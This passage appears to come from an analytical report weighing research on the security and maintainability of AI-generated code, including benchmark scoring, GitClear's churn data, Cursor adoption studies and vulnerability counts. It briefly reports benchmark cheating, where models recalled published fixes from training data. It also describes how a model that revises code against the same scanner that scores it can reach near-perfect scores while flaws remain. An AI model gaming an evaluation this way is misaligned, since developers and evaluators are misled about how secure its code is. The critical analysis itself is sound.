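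Scoring errors and cheating make the results less certain. Compagna found that the scoring program counted failed tests without checking which ones had failed. In one case it allowed three failures, so it passed a solution with two as secure, although one of the two was the only new security test. He also confirmed 182 cases of cheating. In 137 of them, the model recalled the published fix from its training data, sometimes down to the comments. After Endor Labs corrected for these problems, the security score of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. A recalled fix protects a real project as well as one the model works out itself, but a model can't recall fixes to a company's private code.

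### What prompts, scanners and AI reviewers can remove

The main objection to these tests is that developers don't have to ship a model's first answer. They can ask for secure code, run a scanner and have the model fix what the scanner finds, or give the code to an AI reviewer. A study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, tested some of these steps. The security company Checkmarx initiated and paid for the study, but Kabanov's organisation controlled the choice of tests and models.

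Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Kabanov ran four models on 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short pieces of code. Two of the models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash, and the others were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but code that was both working and free of the targeted flaw only 24% to 36% of the time. Kabanov then tried several remedies:

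- A general instruction to follow good security practice added 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in real projects.
- Telling the model to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.
- Requiring the model to write a threat model first, which is an account of how an attacker might abuse the feature, raised the share of working and secure answers to 43% to 49%.
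- Adding a separate security review after the code was written raised that share to 47% to 56%.

The threat model and the review together used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone, and they raised the share of tasks with a working and secure answer by roughly 20 percentage points. Because an AI model did both steps, this weakens the claim that removing flaws takes skilled engineers, though about half of the tasks still ended without such an answer. In several cases that Kabanov audited, the model included the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code. Models seem able to identify defences that they don't apply, which may be why a separate review helped when a reminder hardly did.

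Vonk reports Veracode's conclusion that a mid-priced model using Veracode's scanner to repair its code beats the best model without a scanner. That may be right, but a test can't establish it if the same scanner both guides the repairs and scores the result. A model that keeps revising its code until the scanner finds no flaws will score close to 100%, even if the code has flaws the scanner can't detect. An independent set of security tests, like those in SusVibes, would give a fairer measure.

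Anthropic's retrospective check of its own automated reviewer showed that AI reviewers can also catch problems that people miss. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Yet GPT-5.5 left most of the SusVibes tasks without a secure solution. Its skill at finding flaws suggests that language models can reason about security, and that a company could get much safer code by having the model inspect its own work as an attacker would. GPT-5.5 is on general sale, so attackers can also use it to search for flaws in code released without that inspection.

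## Records of real software projects

Programmers keep their code in version-control systems such as Git, which store every change with its author and date. GitClear has published the best-known studies of these records.

### How GitClear classifies changes

Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, sorted changed lines into six types:

- Added lines are new.
- Deleted lines disappear and don't return for at least two weeks.
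- Updated lines differ from an existing line by about three words or fewer.
- Moved lines go unchanged into another file or function.
- Copied lines appear in more than one file or function in the same commit.
- Find-and-replace lines swap one piece of text for another in three or more places.

Churn overlaps with these types, since a programmer can add a line one day and revise it the next week. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring, because programmers who turn existing code into a shared function usually move it. It counts copied lines only within a single commit, so if an AI tool writes a new version of a routine that the project has had since last year, GitClear records it as added.

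### The projection for 2024

The study covered 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. About two thirds came from private companies and the rest from open-source projects, according to DevClass. Harding and Kloster projected that churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level. GitClear's next annual report measured what happened, and LeadDev and Maric (2026), in *The copilot paradox*, relay its figures:

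| Share of changed lines | 2021 | 2023 | Projected for 2024 | Measured for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 39.5% | 42.3% | 43.6% | 46% |
| Moved | 24.8% | 16.9% | 13.4% | Under 10% |
| Copied | 8.4% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Churn | 3.6% | 5.5% | 7.1% | 5.7% |

The projection overestimated churn and underestimated the other three changes. Harding and Kloster say that an OpenAI model made it with a "quadratic regression", which fits a curve to past data. But each projected figure is the 2023 figure plus the change since 2022. Churn had risen from 3.97% to 5.53%, and adding another 1.56 points gives 7.09%. A straight line fitted to all four years would have given 5.9%, close to the measured value, while a quadratic curve would have given 7.4%.

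GitClear has also revised its past figures. Churn for 2022 was 4.0% in the first report but 3.3% in GitClear's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), which put churn for 2025 at 5.1%. Comparing years within a report is therefore safer than comparing them across reports. Maric gives a rise from 3.1% to 5.7% over the period of the second report, an increase of 84%, which is less than the projected doubling.

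The analytics company Larridin still cites the 7.1% figure as GitClear's measured churn for 2025, although the figure GitClear published for that year is two percentage points lower.

### Later reports

GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covered 211 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2024. For the first time, copied lines outnumbered moved ones. How much duplication increased depends on the measure. Copied lines rose by about half between 2021 and 2024, GitClear's headline was "4x more code cloning", and LeadDev reported an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks of five or more lines.

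GitClear's 2026 study covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev reports that duplication is up 81%, moved code is down 70%, and changes to code untouched for over a year are down 74%. New code makes 35% fewer calls to other functions. The 81% rise in duplicated blocks is hard to reconcile with the earlier eightfold rise unless GitClear changed its definition or its base year. LeadDev calls the baseline "pre-AI", but the data begin in 2023, when millions of programmers already used Copilot.

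The study also found 47% more error masking, which is code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause. For example:

```python
try:
    charge(card, amount)
except Exception:
    pass
```

GitClear counts constructs that can hide errors, including blocks that catch them and operators that skip missing values. For example, a program that catches a payment error and ignores it may carry on as though the payment had succeeded. Careful programmers use the same constructs to handle failures they expect, so the count includes some good code.

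In January 2026 GitClear compared individual developers for the first time, using records of AI use from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) analyzed 2,172 developer-weeks from late 2025. Heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users, and regular users had about 9 times as much churn.

Most of the difference in output between regular AI users and non-users came from differences between the developers themselves. Harding lists seniority, work at start-ups and bursts of concentrated programming as likely reasons. When he compared regular users with themselves a year earlier, their output had risen by only about 25%. The ninefold gap in churn is also between different people, so AI may account for only a small part of it. Regular users produced about 4.2 times as much work as non-users, so they had roughly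 twice as much churn for the same output. They copied 4.1 times as many lines, so they duplicated no more than non-users relative to output.

### What else could explain the trends

GitClear's yearly trends do not show which lines AI wrote. Harding and Kloster reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and the spread of Copilot, but they assumed Copilot's share was 0% in 2021, 5% to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Anything that grew slowly in 2022 and quickly in 2023 would correlate with churn about as well. Bowley suggests tech industry layoffs as another possible cause in *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*.

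GitClear's sample changed too. *Coding on Copilot*, a GitClear draft that includes the raw counts, lists 643 projects in 2021 and 1,294 in 2023. If the added projects were younger, they would have had less old code to reorganise. Programmers moved about 9.04 million lines in each of those years, and the moved share fell by nearly a third because they made more changes of other kinds. Moved lines per person committing code fell by 19%, which is a real decline in the sample but a smaller one than the shares suggest.

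Harding acknowledges that churn has many causes, such as changing requirements, and calls it far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code". GitClear's 2024 report recommends analytics tools, including its own, to detect the problems it describes. The company's January 2026 report, however, was favourable to AI in several respects.

In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about churn on 151 projects whose developers had mentioned using ChatGPT or Copilot. Using GitClear's two-week definition, they compared churn in the year before the first mention with churn in the year after. Line churn fell significantly in 87 projects and rose in 33. Of the 149 projects with enough data to test for a break in the trend at adoption, 119 had none, and the rest split evenly between upward and downward trends. Developers may have used the tools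 before they mentioned them, which would blur any effect, but a general surge in churn should still have been visible.

Later studies follow code that agents wrote. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that people and tools did not modify agents' code sooner than human code in the same projects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that such comparisons can easily reverse depending on how researchers track and weight the lines. The same code by the agent Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner.

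The results also depend on how long researchers track the code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI-generated files received about half as many commits as human-written ones in their first month. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found little difference after 7 days and more follow-up work on AI-involved code after 30 and 90 days. If that pattern holds generally, GitClear's two-week window misses much of the rework.

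Evidence on bugs is also mixed. Khosravani and Mockus found that AI commits came immediately before bug fixes to the same file less often than chance would predict. Yet the share of commits that fixed bugs rose in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. The two findings are compatible if teams use the agent to fix old bugs, and Claude Code's commits did mention bug fixes more often than human commits.

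### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring cause and effect. It studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Some teams save Cursor's configuration files alongside their code, which shows when they adopted the editor. The study matched 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that did not.

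Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups change over time. They fitted a model to the months without Cursor, with a separate baseline for each project and each month, and used it to predict how the adopters would have developed without the tool. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual and predicted results. Unlike GitClear's yearly averages, this method controls for both fixed differences between projects and trends that affect all of them.

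| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added | +29%, concentrated in the first two months |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% |
| Code complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, not statistically significant |

The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow, for example because of nested conditions. Warnings and complexity stayed high after the speed gain disappeared. The duplication result only weakly supports GitClear's main complaint, though He and colleagues saw signs of a modest increase among the heaviest users.

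A second analysis held the size of the codebase constant. The effect on warnings disappeared, so adopters had more warnings to deal with mainly because they had more code. Complexity still rose by 9%. The paper's discussion gives the figure as 25%, but 9% matches its published coefficient.

The coefficients also imply that a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines a project adds the next month by about 22%, which is too little to cancel the initial gain. Hao He and colleagues suspect that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

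He et al. assume that the projects that adopted Cursor would otherwise have developed like the matched projects. That assumption would fail if teams adopted Cursor because they were about to build something complicated. The researchers found no sign of diverging trends before adoption, but this can't rule out a change of plan in the month of adoption. Half of the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, and companies with compulsory review might catch more problems.

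The same pattern appears with newer agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied a similar design to projects that began accepting pull requests from agents, and found that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by 39%. Projects that already used an AI code editor had little or no lasting gain in speed.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that code quality suffered less where teams had saved structured instructions for their agents with the code, though teams that write such instructions may also be more careful in other ways. The 40 projects with the most advanced set-ups still had a 31% rise in the density of duplicated lines. That is the best support here for GitClear's view of duplication, although the sample is small.

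### Delivery stability

Google's DORA research programme surveys software professionals about how quickly their teams release changes and how often those changes cause failures. Harding and Kloster had predicted that its 2024 survey would show more failures. Maric reports that AI adoption was associated with 7.2% lower delivery stability and 1.5% lower throughput in the survey of over 39,000 people. According to LeadDev, the 7.2% figure applies to each 25% increase in AI use.

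The link with instability has persisted. In the 2025 survey, instability was AI's second-largest estimated effect, after a gain in individual effectiveness, according to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*. LeadDev reports that DORA's 2026 analysis also pointed to instability.

These results are consistent with individuals working faster while their teams' releases break more often. But they rely on respondents' reports about their own teams, and teams with unstable software may turn to AI because they are behind.

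### Can AI repay technical debt cheaply?

Harding warns that duplicated code burdens later maintainers. The opposing view is that AI greatly reduces that burden. If an agent can merge five versions of a routine in an afternoon, a team may reasonably leave them alone until they cause trouble. Waiting may even help, because next year's agent will probably merge them better.

Agents can already do some of this maintenance. *Autonomous Refactoring for Perfective Maintenance at Scale* (Mockus, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents built to refactor code. In their experiment, Borg and colleagues found no significant extra burden when AI-assisted code changed hands once. The analytics company DX (2026) reports that maintainability is improving while developers' confidence in their changes is falling. It also notes that even if agents do all the maintenance, the company still has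 to pay for them to reread a bloated codebase for each task.

GitClear's figures for moved code and for changes to old code, both signs of refactoring, have fallen steeply. They should be rising if easier repair were already common practice. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* also found that people still do most of the upkeep of agents' code, making almost nine in ten of the later commits that modify it. Technical debt may have become easier to fix, but there is little sign in these records that teams are fixing it.

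The most striking evidence that AI can make rewriting software faster and less laborious comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving about 535,000 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Software teams have traditionally avoided rewrites this large because they could occupy a whole team for a year or more.

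Porting a program suits an agent unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, and the agent can run both on the same input and compare the results. Someone merging five similar routines has no such reference, since each may contain a rule that some customer depends on. Bun's creator also knew the program thoroughly, and Anthropic, which sells Claude, owns Bun. The 11 days cover writing the new version. They don't account for any defects that users run into later or the time engineers need to learn half a million lines they did not write.

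### Counting published vulnerabilities

Researchers at Georgia Tech run the Vibe Security Radar, which counts publicly reported vulnerabilities that they can trace to AI coding tools. They start from the commit that fixed a flaw, work back to the one that introduced it, and check that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author line. Each confirmed case is a flaw in real software, so it is more concrete evidence of harm than a failed test task or a rise in churn.

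A count of flaws traced to AI-generated code misses those in AI code that carries no recognisable label, which may be most of it. It also misses flaws in private software and flaws that nobody has found yet. A rising total could mean that AI writes worse code, that it writes more code, or that people are searching harder now that AI has made flaws easier to find.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests made by five coding agents and by people between December 2024 and July 2025. The odds that a change contained a "security smell", such as a password written into the code, were 37% lower for the agents than for people. A smell is only a warning sign, and many serious vulnerabilities have none, but the result does not suggest that the agents were generally more careless than people working on similar projects.
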